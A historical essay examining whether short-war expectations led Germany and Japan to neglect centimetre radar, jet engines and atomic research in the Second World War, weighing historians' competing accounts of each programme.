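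German engineers went from wreckage to a working copy in about four months. By the committee's second meeting, on 17 March, Telefunken's valve laboratory had its own magnetron to compare with a captured one. On 1 June the committee saw the first radar of the batch, which had German valves and still needed a few days of wiring. Later that month it was discussing trials from the top of a tower in Berlin and from an aircraft at 6,000 metres.

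Making these sets in quantity was much harder. Telefunken was too busy to make all the magnetrons, so a company that mostly built X-ray equipment took on the work and reached ten a week in July. Then bombs destroyed its factory, and the committee could plan on only five a month from Telefunken. Good magnets were so scarce that some German copies used British ones taken from wrecks. The first copy had a range of 6 kilometres on a test flight, when it should have had at least 20. Receivers that detected H2S transmissions were easier to make, and by the end of the year German night fighters were using them to find the bombers.

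Bauer blames these difficulties on bombing and a shortage of qualified engineers, and denies that German scientists failed to understand the technology. The speed with which they copied the captured set supports him on their understanding. But copying a working device is much easier than inventing one, so the quick copying does not show that Germany could have had centimetre radar in 1940. Keeping a few researchers on centimetre waves in 1939 would still have been a small and useful precaution. They might have found a powerful source themselves, and even if they had not, Germany would have had more people able to exploit the captured set. Germany had largely caught up by late 1944, but by then it had too few aircraft to carry the new radars.

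### Jet engines after February 1940

The popular account is much more specific about jets than about radar. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Göring's decree left only about 35 engineers on the jet program, and that the first large order for engines, for 80 of them, did not come until 1942. But the same article also reports that in March 1940, a month after the air ministry had supposedly stopped jet development, it gave the aircraft manufacturer Heinkel a contract to develop a jet fighter, the He 280, as a backup to Messerschmitt's Me 262.

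*The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons* (Budrass, 2018) gives further reasons for doubt. Citing the German historian Ralf Schabel, Budrass reports that in February 1939 the ministry planned to spend about 25 million marks (£2.27 million at the exchange rate of the time) on jet and rocket engines in 1940 and 1941. Power Jets, the company of the jet pioneer Frank Whittle, received £1.3 million from the British government between 1939 and the end of 1943.

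The figure doesn't show that anyone spent the money after Göring's order, because the ministry made the plan a year earlier. It also covers rockets as well as jets. Staff numbers are better evidence. Heinkel moved its jet work into a separate company in April 1941, and that company employed 295 people from the start. Hermione Giffard, a historian who generally thinks less of the German effort, counts about thirty people working on jets at Heinkel alone by 1940. A national total of 35 would leave almost nobody for Junkers and BMW, yet Junkers had an engine running in autumn 1940.

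Germany's way of funding research also made it hard to stop by decree. The ministry expected manufacturers to fund development largely from their profits on aircraft and engines already in production, and Heinkel paid for much of its jet work itself. Göring could refuse to buy the result, but cutting the ministry's budget would not have ended the work.

These dates, from Budrass and Air & Space Forces Magazine, show how the program went on after the order:

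| Date | Event | Months after the order |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Heinkel receives a contract for the He 280 | 1 |
| October 1940 | Junkers first runs the Jumo 004A engine | 8 |
| April 1941 | The He 280 makes its first powered flight | 14 |
| July 1942 | The Me 262 first flies on jet engines alone | 29 |
| May 1943 | The ministry decides to mass-produce the Jumo 004B | 39 |
| June 1944 | The Jumo 004B enters full production | 52 |

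Most of the time passed after October 1940, when Junkers already had an engine to test and the order's deadline was near.

### Problems that the order did not cause

Heat was the main difficulty. The British made turbine blades from an alloy that was about half nickel. Junkers first used one with 30% and later one with almost none, and these blades lasted only about 25 hours. Junkers could use good steel in the original Jumo 004A because it built so few. To make thousands, it had to redesign the engine around materials that Germany had, which Budrass considers as hard as designing it in the first place. Junkers began the redesign soon after the first run in October 1940. The new engine, the Jumo 004B, had hollow blades that shed heat better, and it weighed 100 kilograms less than the 004A.

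It is debatable whether Germany was too short of nickel to avoid the redesign. The redesign saved about 60 kilograms of nickel per engine, or roughly 400 tonnes across the nearly 6,500 jet engines that Germany eventually built. A government that put jets first might have found that much. Sheet-metal blades were also easier to produce, so Junkers may have had a second reason to choose them. Jets therefore lacked these alloys partly because Germany chose to use the metals elsewhere, as well as because it could not supply enough. But submarines had the stronger claim on the metals, which reflected priorities between weapons rather than expectations about how long the war would last.

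The air force also helped by relaxing its standards. It had required engines to run 100 hours between overhauls. In 1942 an investigation found that the average Messerschmitt 109 fighter on the eastern front was lost or damaged beyond repair after 65 hours of service, and the average Focke-Wulf 190 in the west after 25. These findings made a jet engine that wore out in 25 hours acceptable. The air force had no such evidence in 1940, and more money for Junkers would not have produced it.

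Even this short life was a large improvement on the engines of the first experimental Me 262, which lasted only four or five hours, according to *The German Jet Me-262 in 1944* (Bradsher, 2014). In late 1943, months after the decision to mass-produce the Jumo 004B, its turbine began to vibrate destructively, and Junkers needed help from a Heinkel engineer to fix the problem.

Fuel caused much less trouble. Engineers preferred diesel because it is harder to ignite by accident, but Germany had to make most of its diesel from coal, and the navy wanted it for submarines. On 25 May 1943, at the meeting that approved mass production, Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft procurement, solved the problem by switching two of the air force's own fuel plants to diesel.

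Officials also had their own reasons for holding the aircraft back. Bradsher suggests that the air force rejected the Me 262 after its successful flights in 1942 because it seemed too complicated and would have required extensive retraining of pilots. Production at the time also favoured bombers. Willy Messerschmitt was making good money from propeller fighters, and Milch preferred a new propeller fighter to the jet until spring 1943. Hitler then asked Milch not to let the Me 262 reduce the output of other fighters. If Hitler had expected to win soon, he would have had little need for either the jet or the other fighters.

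### Giffard and Budrass on why Germany built jets

Giffard (2016), in *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, argues that Germany built so many jet engines largely because they were a cheaper replacement for piston engines, the conventional kind that drives a propeller. In Giffard's account, the air force would have kept powerful piston engines if they had not been so expensive to make and improve, and Germany's desperate situation forced the change. Britain built fewer jet engines but finished the war with more and better designs. *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*, Professional Engineering's critical review of Giffard's earlier doctoral work, cites a count of 745 British engines, about a ninth of the German total.

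Budrass thinks that treating the jet engine as a cheap substitute belittles a serious and well-funded project. Messerschmitt had told the air ministry in March 1938 that bigger piston engines were pointless for fighters, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound and propellers lose efficiency. German designers therefore wanted a new engine and a new airframe together, well before Germany was desperate. Milch also accepted disruption that a manager looking only for a cheap substitute had reason to avoid. To mass-produce the engine, Junkers had to retool much of its factories, and it lost output while its workers learned to build it.

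In *What is technical success?*, Giffard (2018) replied that Budrass had attacked arguments her book does not make, such as that Germany adopted jets to save aviation petrol. The book's central claim is that officials knowingly gave up reliability, performance and even safety to get jets into the air quickly and in large numbers. Concentration camp prisoners built many of the engines underground in the Harz mountains, alongside V-2 rockets, and Giffard thinks the Germans made so many jets partly because prisoners could build them in those conditions.

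Budrass is more convincing about the early years, when the staff numbers and the Jumo 004A's first run show real commitment. But Budrass relies heavily on the May 1943 meeting, at which the head of engine development called the Jumo 004 more mature than any piston engine. Serious vibrations appeared within months, so the official was either too optimistic or promoting the program. Budrass also accepts that output rose so fast in 1944 partly because Germany was cancelling bombers. Junkers lost much of 1.6 billion marks in contracts, moved its idle workers to jets, and raised its jet engine output from 234 in the second quarter to 894 in the third.

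Whether Budrass or Giffard is right makes little difference to premise 3. If Budrass is right, the program had strong support throughout and the order did not deprive it of resources. If Giffard is right, the air force had little reason to want an unreliable jet in 1941 or 1942, and even if Junkers had finished an engine sooner, it might have gone unused until Germany's situation got worse.

### How much delay the order caused

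A new engine normally took four to five years. Development of the Jumo 004 began in 1939, so it was due in 1943 or 1944, and it reached full production in June 1944. The program therefore took about as long as an ordinary one, although the Jumo 004 was a new kind of engine made from poor materials. The order could have caused a year's delay only if Junkers would otherwise have finished at the fast end of the range.

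Britain offers a rough comparison. Giffard dates its decision to produce jets to February 1940, the same month as Göring's order, yet its first jet fighter also entered service in 1944. Budrass objects that the British gave jets a low priority until they met German ones in combat, so this was not an all-out effort. Still, Britain's early official commitment was not enough to bring jets into service by 1943.

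The order could have caused some delay by taking away junior staff or by making the ministry slower to buy engines. This can't be ruled out, because no record shows what Junkers would have done without the order. A delay of a few months is plausible. A year is close to the upper limit, and would require all the other causes of delay to have mattered less than they seem to. The order probably contributed even less to the delay in centimetre radar, because Germany had given up that research in 1939 and then turned down the 20-centimetre set for reasons of urgency.

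Even an extra year might not have helped Germany much. American investigators concluded after the war that if the roughly 1,400 German jets had been available six months earlier, with good pilots, they would have sharply increased Allied losses but might not have changed the course of the war. When the jets did arrive, they were heavily outnumbered. On 10 April 1945, about 60 Me 262s attacked more than 1,000 Allied aircraft. They shot down 27, and Germany lost 31 jets.

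Premise 4 needs separate treatment, because an order can be bad even if people ignore it. Given what the ministry already knew, Göring's order was a bad one to apply to jet research. Messerschmitt had told the ministry two years earlier that propeller fighters were approaching their limits, so a better engine would be valuable to Germany after the war as well as during it. The research was also cheap. The case for gambling everything on the offensive in the west doesn't justify the order either, because that offensive began in May. Extra steel or machine tools might have helped the army by then, but a jet engineer moved to other work in February could have contributed very little.

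## Why Germany did not try to build an atomic bomb in 1942

Unlike a jet fighter, which might have helped Germany in a long war, an atomic bomb could have decided the outcome. Germany also had a head start, since Hahn had discovered fission in Berlin and the German army opened the world's first military office for nuclear energy in 1939. Yet its uranium project stayed small, and in 1942 the army handed it over to civilians. If Germany ever missed out on a decisive weapon because it expected a quick victory, the atomic bomb should be the example.

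### The army's uranium project

In April 1939 the chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth told the Army Ordnance Office, which developed the army's weapons, in a letter that fission might yield a powerful explosive. In June the office set up a nuclear section under the physicist Kurt Diebner. Around the outbreak of war, the office took over research that a civilian body had begun. Its most important recruit was Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and probably the leading theoretical physicist still in Germany.

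Heisenberg was doubtful about a bomb from the start. According to *Serpent 2 simulations of the historic Haigerloch B8 nuclear reactor of 1945* (Wiesenmüller, Huaccho Zavala and colleagues, 2025), he told a conference in October 1939 that a bomb was conceivable in principle, but that technical and economic problems ruled one out for the next few years. In a report he finished that December, quoted in Walker's *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (2005), he concluded that nearly pure uranium-235 was the only way to make explosives several powers of ten stronger than existing ones.

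Work on the project continued after Göring's order. Heisenberg completed the second part of his report on 29 February 1940, less than four weeks later. In July his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker described the other route to a bomb, through the element now called plutonium. Within about a year he had applied for a patent that mentioned using the element in a bomb.

According to Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, fewer than a hundred people worked on the project, spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities. The project cost about 10 million marks over the whole war, a sixtieth of what I.G. Farben spent on its plant at Auschwitz.

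### The army's review in the winter of 1941–42

In a report of 27 November 1941 that did not mention explosives, Heisenberg wrote that a working reactor would need 5 to 10 tonnes each of uranium metal and heavy water. He said Germany could not expect to make heavy water on a large scale in 1942 unless it assigned far more people to the work.

On 5 December, two days before Pearl Harbor, the Ordnance Office summoned the directors of the institutes involved. According to Walker, this was the first time it asked when the new weapons would be ready and whether they could affect the outcome of the war.

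Popp and de Klerk link the meeting to a demand that the office concentrate on projects that would produce results within nine months. Their source for the meeting is a 1957 book by Diebner and Erich Bagge, who both took part, so the nine-month figure may come from memory. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) describes an order to end any research that could not produce something usable before the war ended. A weapon expected in 1943 would have missed the nine-month deadline but might have been allowed under this order.

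Both versions are cut-off rules, and a nine-month limit would have been about as strict as Göring's. But the army imposed its rule because the war was going badly. The campaign in the east had stalled, and Hitler wanted industry to produce arms more efficiently.

In February 1942 Diebner and his colleagues summarized the project in a report. They estimated that an explosive would need about 10 to 100 kilograms of material. Once they had enough uranium and heavy water, they wanted to build an experimental reactor, and then to work on a practical reactor, military uses such as powering ships, and an explosive. They did not yet know enough about plutonium to make a firm prediction.

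The army concluded that nuclear weapons would not decide the war for either side, and transferred the project to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body. The army also called up Harteck and Weizsäcker for military service, and Heisenberg and a colleague had to use their connections to get the orders reversed. The physicists now had a strong personal reason to make their work sound important without promising anything they could not deliver. On 26 February Heisenberg told an audience of political and industrial leaders that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of unimaginable power, but would be very hard to obtain.

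### Speer and the physicists in June 1942

Heisenberg spoke again on 4 June, this time to the new armaments minister, Albert Speer, and several generals. The text of the talk survives. He reported that an experiment in Leipzig with 150 litres of heavy water and 600 kilograms of uranium had, for the first time, produced more neutrons than the physicists put in. An apparatus three to six times as wide should sustain a chain reaction. Because volume grows with the cube of the width, that meant 27 to 216 times as much material.

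Heisenberg then raised the possibility of explosives a million times as powerful as existing ones, which Germany might be able to make "one day" after it had a reactor. He added that if the war with America lasted several more years, nuclear energy might suddenly become decisive. He thus tied the value of the research to the length of the war, much as the decision rule does. He used this to argue for continuing the work, but did not ask for a crash program.

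Much of the rest of the story comes from memoirs. Speer wrote that he offered to build cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for nuclear experiments, at least as large as the American ones, and that Heisenberg declined because German physicists lacked experience with them. Speer also recalled the physicists telling him to expect nothing for three or four years. Heisenberg's talk, as Walker quotes it, was vaguer, saying only that such developments usually took a long time and that progress depended on getting materials. If the physicists did give Speer that estimate, it was sensible. It implied a bomb between mid-1945 and mid-1946, and the Americans, with far greater resources, tested theirs in July 1945.

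Speer said he reported on the meeting to Hitler later that month, but only briefly. Milch, who had helped arrange the meeting, remembered the scientists as unconvincing.

The army had given its verdict months before the June meeting, which the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats as the point when Germany abandoned the idea of a bomb. Speer did not close the project, and Walker's later book, *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), describes him deciding to support it generously. His funding was in effect a hedge, and a reactor would also have had post-war value as a source of power.

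### From unnecessary to too slow

Walker argues, in a summary for the Deutsches Museum in Munich, that Germany did not seem to need powerful new weapons from September 1939 until the autumn of 1941, while its armies were winning. In his account, once the invasion of the Soviet Union had stalled, the army examined the research closely and decided that it could not affect the outcome of the war.

Popp and his co-authors reject much of Walker's interpretation but accept something close to the first stage. They write that after the fall of France, a bomb seemed unnecessary and nobody thought about what it might add to German power.

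The evidence that optimism about the war influenced the project at this stage is circumstantial. In *Eine Waffenschmiede?* Walker infers it from the military situation and cites no bomb proposal that officials rejected because they thought victory was close. Heisenberg had also called a bomb too slow in October 1939, eight months before France fell. His reason is hard to separate from the expectation of a short war, because a weapon that needs five years is too slow only if the war will be over by then. At most, optimism in 1940 explains why nobody tried to enlarge the project, since it did not cause anyone to cut it.

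If the Ordnance Office had known in the summer of 1940 that the war would last until May 1945, it would have had good reason to reconsider a weapon that might take four or five years. The same information would have changed very little in February 1942, because only 39 months were left. The United States needed about three years from the formal start of its project, even with factories that nobody was bombing and a great deal of research already done.

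Short-war expectations do not explain the verdict on the bomb, because even an official who expected three more years of war could have concluded that Germany would not have one in time. Such expectations arguably survived into the second stage, since the German high command still hoped to defeat the Soviet Union in 1942, and they may help explain why the limit was as short as nine months.

### Industry and materials

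The simplest alternative to Walker's account is that Germany could not have built a bomb whatever its leaders expected. This is very convincing for a uranium bomb. Popp and colleagues compare Germany's resources with those needed for the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which used nearly 1% of American electricity by the end of the war. Germany generated less than a third as much electricity, so similar plants would have taken about 3% of its supply. They would also have been enormous targets for bombers.

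German enrichment research never came near this scale. Harteck and Groth spent well over a year trying to separate uranium with heated tubes, then gave up in 1941 because the only practical uranium gas barely separated. They turned to centrifuges, which spin a gas so that heavier molecules move outwards. After the war, the American physicist Jesse Beams, whose design they had copied, examined their work. He judged that they had finished the war well behind where the Americans were in late 1943, when the United States dropped its own centrifuge project.

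The case of plutonium is less clear-cut. Germany produced only about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal in the whole war, while one American pilot reactor held 100 tonnes. But this shortage was partly a matter of priorities, because Germany had plenty of ore. Popp and de Klerk report that about 370 tonnes of uranium oxide reached Germany from Belgium during the war, and that none of it went to the uranium project.

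Heavy water was scarcer. Its only large producer was a plant in occupied Norway, which at first made 10 kilograms a month. Harteck's improvements eventually raised this to 180. Even at that rate, producing Heisenberg's minimum of 5 tonnes would have taken 28 months.

That amount would have been enough for an experiment but not for a bomb. A reactor running on natural uranium makes about three quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, and the Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms. A 100-megawatt reactor could make that much in 80 days. The first American heavy-water reactor contained 6.3 tonnes of heavy water and ran at 0.3 megawatts, so it would have needed about 73 years to make the same amount.

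### Graphite, reactor layout and critical mass

Another explanation is that German physicists made mistakes. In the best-known version, Walther Bothe of Heidelberg mismeasured how many neutrons graphite absorbs, which led the army to reject this cheap material in favour of scarce heavy water. The first American reactors used graphite.

Historians have largely abandoned this story, though they disagree about what should replace it. Walker writes that the physicist Wilhelm Hanle told the army that impurities had spoiled Bothe's result. The army accepted that very pure graphite would probably work, but thought that purifying it would cost too much. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, found that American and German scientists both used a wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons. The Americans' advantage was exceptionally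 pure petroleum coke. German manufacturers made graphite from coal, which left more boron in it, and boron absorbs neutrons strongly. EPJ H's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* therefore calls the choice of heavy water a rational response to the materials available.

Popp and de Klerk changed their minds about the decision against graphite. In 2023 they called it scientifically unconvincing and blamed it for a two-year delay. In 2026, writing with Reed, they called it correct and Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct", which goes further than the graphite study they rely on. The best remaining evidence of a mistake is a 1947 letter in which Siemens told Heisenberg that it could easily have made purer graphite, though nobody had asked the company to prove that during the war.

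Reactor layout did cause some delay. Heisenberg long preferred flat plates of uranium because they made the calculations easier, although Diebner got better results with cubes. Heisenberg's group had switched to cubes by the last experiment, B8, in April 1945. It hung 664 uranium cubes in about 1.5 tonnes of heavy water in a former beer cellar at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany.

Wiesenmüller and colleagues simulated the B8 reactor with modern software and found that every 100 neutrons in one generation led to about 95 in the next, so any chain reaction died out. They also judged the layout close to the best possible in the circumstances. The main obstacle was a shortage of heavy water. The reactor needed almost two and a half times as much as it had.

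Park, Zhao and colleagues got a slightly lower figure of 94 neutrons in *Nuclear Forensics of the B8*. They calculated that even a better arrangement would have needed at least 1,500 cubes and 3,390 litres of heavy water, while B8 had 1,400 litres. Heisenberg claimed after the war that a little more uranium, or just under 50% more heavy water, would have been enough. Both simulations contradict his claim about the heavy water and differ only on whether he had enough uranium.

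The last alleged error concerns the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. On this account, Heisenberg thought a bomb needed tonnes of uranium-235, so he had no reason to recommend one. He probably never worked out the figure during the war. In August 1945 he and nine other German scientists were being held at Farm Hall, an English country house where the British secretly recorded them. His first attempt at the calculation, after they heard about Hiroshima, was badly wrong, but he did better about a week later.

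But the army's decision did not depend on such an error. Its own report of February 1942 estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of material. That range includes the roughly 70 kilograms of enriched uranium that Oak Ridge had made by August 1945, which was enough for one bomb. The estimate seems to have been little more than an informed guess, since the report's short chapter on explosives cited no research. Even so, it was good enough to show that obtaining the material would be the hard part.

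### Whether the physicists held back

Popp and de Klerk argue that the physicists, and even the Ordnance Office, avoided progress so that politicians would not order a bomb. They list twelve oddities of the project, almost all of which slowed it down. Nobody studied plutonium or the physics of an explosion. Until 1944, Germany had no cyclotron to make traces of plutonium. Heisenberg blocked a plan to bring one from Copenhagen, then turned down Speer's offer to build others.

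Diebner and Heisenberg also treated Harteck oddly in the spring of 1940. Harteck had borrowed 15 tonnes of frozen carbon dioxide from industry to slow neutrons in a reactor experiment. A recent calculation suggests that 12 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide would have been enough for a chain reaction, but they sent him only 185 kilograms. Heisenberg later admitted opposing the experiment because he disliked Harteck trying to do everything at once. In an interview long after the war, he said that he and his colleagues had wanted to avoid being committed to a big effort towards a bomb.

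There is also some evidence from the time. In April 1941 Rudolf Ladenburg, a German physicist living in the United States, passed on a message that Heisenberg was delaying the work as much as he could because he feared the consequences of success. Ladenburg heard this at third hand, from a colleague who had just arrived from Berlin and was carrying the message for somebody else.

Popp and de Klerk admit that they cannot prove their interpretation, because the Ordnance Office's internal papers have not survived. Several of the oddities have ordinary explanations. When Harteck asked for uranium, Germany was producing only about 10 tonnes a year, and the Belgian stocks had not yet arrived. Heisenberg could have protected the Copenhagen cyclotron out of loyalty to his former mentor, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. The choice of heavy water was one of the twelve oddities until Popp and de Klerk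 decided that it had been right.

The physicists told officials about the possibility of a bomb, which is the strongest evidence against a deliberate strategy to keep politicians from thinking about one. Weizsäcker's patent application described a plutonium bomb, and Heisenberg twice told powerful audiences in 1942 that fission could produce an explosive of extraordinary force. Walker concludes from the documents that Heisenberg never delayed the project, but also did not push weapons as hard as he could have. Walker dates a growing unease to the late summer of 1941. That August the Berlin institute applied for a new reactor patent without mentioning explosives, and the word "bomb" almost disappeared from its official papers.

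At Farm Hall the scientists disagreed about their own motives. Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because, on principle, none of the physicists had wanted to succeed. Hahn did not believe him, and Bagge told Diebner that it was absurd to say this of the whole group. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker treats Weizsäcker's remark as the beginning of a legend. Heisenberg told the others that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend that the government employ 120,000 men on a bomb.

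That remark fits several motives, including fear of failing. Abraham Esau, the official who ran the project before and after the army, had warned the physicists that if they talked about a bomb and had none two years later, they would be lost. Gottstein (2016) defends Heisenberg in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* and makes a more modest claim than Popp and de Klerk. He argues that Heisenberg sincerely thought a bomb was not feasible during the war and was happy to be confined to a small reactor. This view fits the evidence best. The physicists did not press for a bomb, but little suggests that they planned to prevent one.

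### Weak leadership

The project was badly led. Karl Becker, the scientifically trained general who ran the Ordnance Office, killed himself in April 1940. His successor, Emil Leeb, had little interest in research and gave the whole research department only 13 lines in his memoirs. Erich Schumann, the head of that department, used to call the project "atomic nonsense". Diebner was a junior official whom the academics did not respect. Early in 1940 the office ordered the groups to keep their results secret even from each other. In 1941 the armed forces drafted ten of the younger staff at the main institute, a case of immediate military needs crowding out research.

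Rivalry also divided Germany's reactor materials between research groups. Science News' *How scientists traced a uranium cube to Nazi Germany’s nuclear reactor program* reports that another German group held about 400 more uranium cubes while Heisenberg was building the B8 reactor. Karl Wirtz, who designed B8 with him, thought Germany could have achieved a chain reaction by pooling its supplies.

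Recent simulations suggest that sharing materials in 1945 would not have been enough for a working reactor. With the other group's uranium cubes, Heisenberg would have had about 1,060. This is more than enough according to Wiesenmüller and colleagues, but well short of the 1,500 in the other study. Both studies put the minimum amount of heavy water at around 3,400 litres. Heisenberg's team had taken about half of Germany's stock to Haigerloch, so the total was probably only about 2,800 litres. Better leadership could have increased production earlier in the war.

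Leadership probably mattered most in the summer of 1940, when the possibility of plutonium became known. The February 1942 report praised plutonium in its introduction and conclusion, but its technical chapters, which drew on some 140 secret papers, contained no work on it. Nobody in charge had told a group to investigate it. Popp and colleagues conclude from this that Germany never began a bomb program, rather than starting one that failed.

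### Whether a start in 1942 could have succeeded

The strongest argument that Germany could have built a bomb in time assumes that Speer or the army committed everything the project could use in early 1942, and that the project then matched the American pace. The Americans took about three years from a formal start in August 1942. At that pace, Germany, starting in February, would have had a bomb in February 1945, three months before it surrendered.

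Walker calls the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942. That is fair for the theory of reactors, but not for much else, as these details from Popp and colleagues show:

| By mid-1942 | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor experiments | First growth in neutrons, with 32 tonnes of graphite | First growth in neutrons, with 140 kilograms of heavy water |
| Plutonium | Small samples since 1941 | None |
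| Cyclotrons | Nine running by 1939 | Only a very small accelerator |
| Theory of a bomb | Essentials known through British work | Half a page on an exploding reactor |

Germany would have had to close these gaps while building a heavy-water industry, a large reactor and a chemical plant to extract plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel. Allied bombing would probably have forced much of this work underground. Germany would also have had to learn how to compress plutonium evenly, which was the hardest part of the American design. German experts' knowledge of shaped explosive charges might have helped with compression, but not with producing the plutonium.

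Popp and colleagues estimate, optimistically by their own account, that a German plutonium program would have taken four years. On that estimate, a program started in February 1942 would have produced a bomb in February 1946, nine months after Germany surrendered. They think a program started by about mid-1940 might have produced a few bombs in 1944, though with a very low chance of success.

In their earlier article, Popp and de Klerk estimated that the first plutonium bombs would have cost Germany only about 100 million marks. They seem to have spread the cost of the American plants over a full year's output of 36 bombs. But even a country that wants only a few bombs must build a reactor and an extraction plant before it gets the first one. Cost was therefore a bigger obstacle than their estimate suggests, although time was probably the decisive one in 1942.

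The army was therefore right not to start a crash program, given what it knew in February 1942. Its clearest mistake was failing to ask earlier for a proper study of how a bomb would work. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists who had left Austria and Germany, wrote one in a few days in the spring of 1940. A German equivalent would have cost very little and been worth doing even if a long war seemed unlikely. Frisch and Peierls seriously underestimated how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, which made the weapon look easier to build than it was, so a more accurate German study might have discouraged the army. But it could also have led the army to take plutonium seriously while there was still some chance of making it in time.

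## Japan's bet on a short war, and its radar and atomic research

Japan's leaders wanted a short war in 1941, but their military chiefs expected a long one and told the emperor so. On 6 September Admiral Nagano, the head of the naval general staff, addressed an Imperial Conference, a meeting in the emperor's presence. He thought Japan could probably beat the British and American fleets if they came out to fight, but he expected the enemy to then switch to a long war and rely on its greater industry. He believed Japan could neither invade the United States nor break its will, and with so few resources at home, it wanted above all to avoid a long war. The speech survives in translation as *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*.

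*Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War* records similar statements from November. The navy minister, Shimada, gave the navy a very good chance in the opening operations. By the third year, though, shortages and weak industry would sap its strength, and it would be hard to feel any confidence in victory. Nagano said he could not foretell whether Japan would have a chance of winning several years on. The navy's own forecasts supported these doubts:

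| Year | Japan's naval strength as a share of America's | Aircraft output, Japanese navy | Aircraft output, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1941 | 75% | – | – |
| 1942 | – | 4,000 | 47,900 |
| 1943 | about 50% | 8,000 | 85,000 |
| 1944 | 30% or less | 12,000 | over 100,000 |

The American totals include army aircraft and the Japanese ones do not, because Japan's army aircraft were of little use over the sea.

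The same forecasts gave Japan's leaders a reason to fight soon. The United States, Britain and the Dutch had cut off Japan's oil that summer, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. If Japan waited, its fuel would run down while the American fleet grew. The leaders feared that a war would go badly after two years, but they thought a later war, or peace on American terms, would be worse.

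### The plan for ending the war

The emperor also asked the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, how the war would end. An army colonel drafted an answer, and the leadership approved it on 15 November. The plan, whose text appears in *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* as "Plan to Speedily Conclude Hostilities", set no date for peace. Under the plan, Japan would seize the oil and other resources of South-East Asia, become self-sufficient, and help Germany and Italy defeat Britain. The United States would then lose the will to continue. Japan would look for a settlement after its southern conquests, after China gave in, or after the war in Europe turned in its favour.

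Japan had little control over the most important step, the defeat of Britain. *Conclusions Reached After Study* records that in late October the same ministries and general staffs had judged that the European war would probably be long and that Germany and Italy could give Japan little help. So the planners were relying on an event they did not expect soon. Hata's *Comparative Analysis of Japan and U.S. Global Strategy 1941-43* describes the plan as fighting for a tie and its basic posture as "protracted endurance". An economic policy from the same week aimed at self-sufficiency in oil, iron ore and shipbuilding by the end of 1943, which would have been pointless in a war of a few months.

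Others were more pessimistic. Ten months before Pearl Harbor, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the main Japanese fleet, warned a friend that taking Guam, the Philippines, Hawaii and even San Francisco would not be enough. According to American Heritage, he said that Japan could win only by marching on Washington and dictating peace in the White House, a remark that sounded like a boast but that he meant as a warning.

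The government had also set up a study group, the Total War Research Institute, in October 1940. *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War* shows that in August 1941 its members played out a war as the cabinet of an imaginary "Blue Country". A history blog, Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), reports that late that month the institute concluded Japan would lose any war with the United States, and that the war ministry and army intelligence made similar estimates. The institute only supplied studies and did not advise the government, so its conclusion is better evidence of what informed people could work out than of what ministers believed.

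These records have to be read carefully. Rear Admiral Sadatoshi Tomioka, who compiled the collection that includes the November plan, had been chief of the operations section at Imperial General Headquarters. After Japan lost the war, he had an interest in showing that the officers there had been realistic. Moriyama writes in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941* that Japanese policy papers were often deliberately vague. Any one member could block a cabinet decision, so officials wrote documents that included both sides of an argument. A July 1941 paper stated that Japan would not shrink from war with Britain and America, but Moriyama considers this a bluff to win over the foreign minister.

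The navy's production forecasts are harder to dismiss as posturing. Even the optimists mostly argued that Japan could survive a long war. On 5 November the head of the Planning Board, which managed Japan's war economy, said Japan had an excellent prospect of sustaining one with captured resources. This supports Wada's view that operations officers foresaw a long total war.

Premise 1 is therefore false for Japan if "expected" means "thought likely". Its leaders already thought the war would be long and gambled anyway, so a better estimate of its length would probably not have stopped them. Their more serious misjudgement was about the enemy's will. Jeffrey Record, in a study for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, finds that the Japanese underestimated the resolve of an angry American public and overestimated how far their own fighting spirit could offset American industry.

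Real overconfidence came after the first victories. Hata writes that around February 1942 the army ministry's research department drew up a scheme for Japanese governors-general in Alaska, Central America and New Zealand, though the government never adopted it. The overconfidence lasted about six months, until the defeat at Midway in June. Japan's radar and atomic research were both growing during those months, which is when the cuts should have come if optimism about the war led Japan to cut research.

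### Early radar and the magnetron

Japan had good radar science before the war. In 1926 the electrical engineer Hidetsugu Yagi invented the aerial that now bears his name, and his colleague Kinjiro Okabe was soon generating centimetre waves with an improved magnetron. By 1939, some months before the British first ran their cavity magnetron, engineers at the Japan Radio Company, working with the navy, had one that produced about 500 watts at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. At a naval review in Tokyo Bay that year, the navy used a 10-centimetre set to detect ships up to 5 kilometres away.

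The armed forces did little with these results. According to the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, neither the army nor the navy made a serious commitment to radar until after war broke out in Europe. They did not learn that Yagi's aerial was useful for radar until 1942, when they captured British equipment at Singapore.

The navy had little interest in radar partly because it feared that a ship using it would give away its position. It also had perhaps the best optical instruments in the world and crews who had trained hard to fight at night. In several early night battles, Japanese lookouts saw American ships before American radar had identified theirs. These were reasonable arguments against relying on radar in 1939, but weak arguments for hardly developing it, since a small research group would have cost little.

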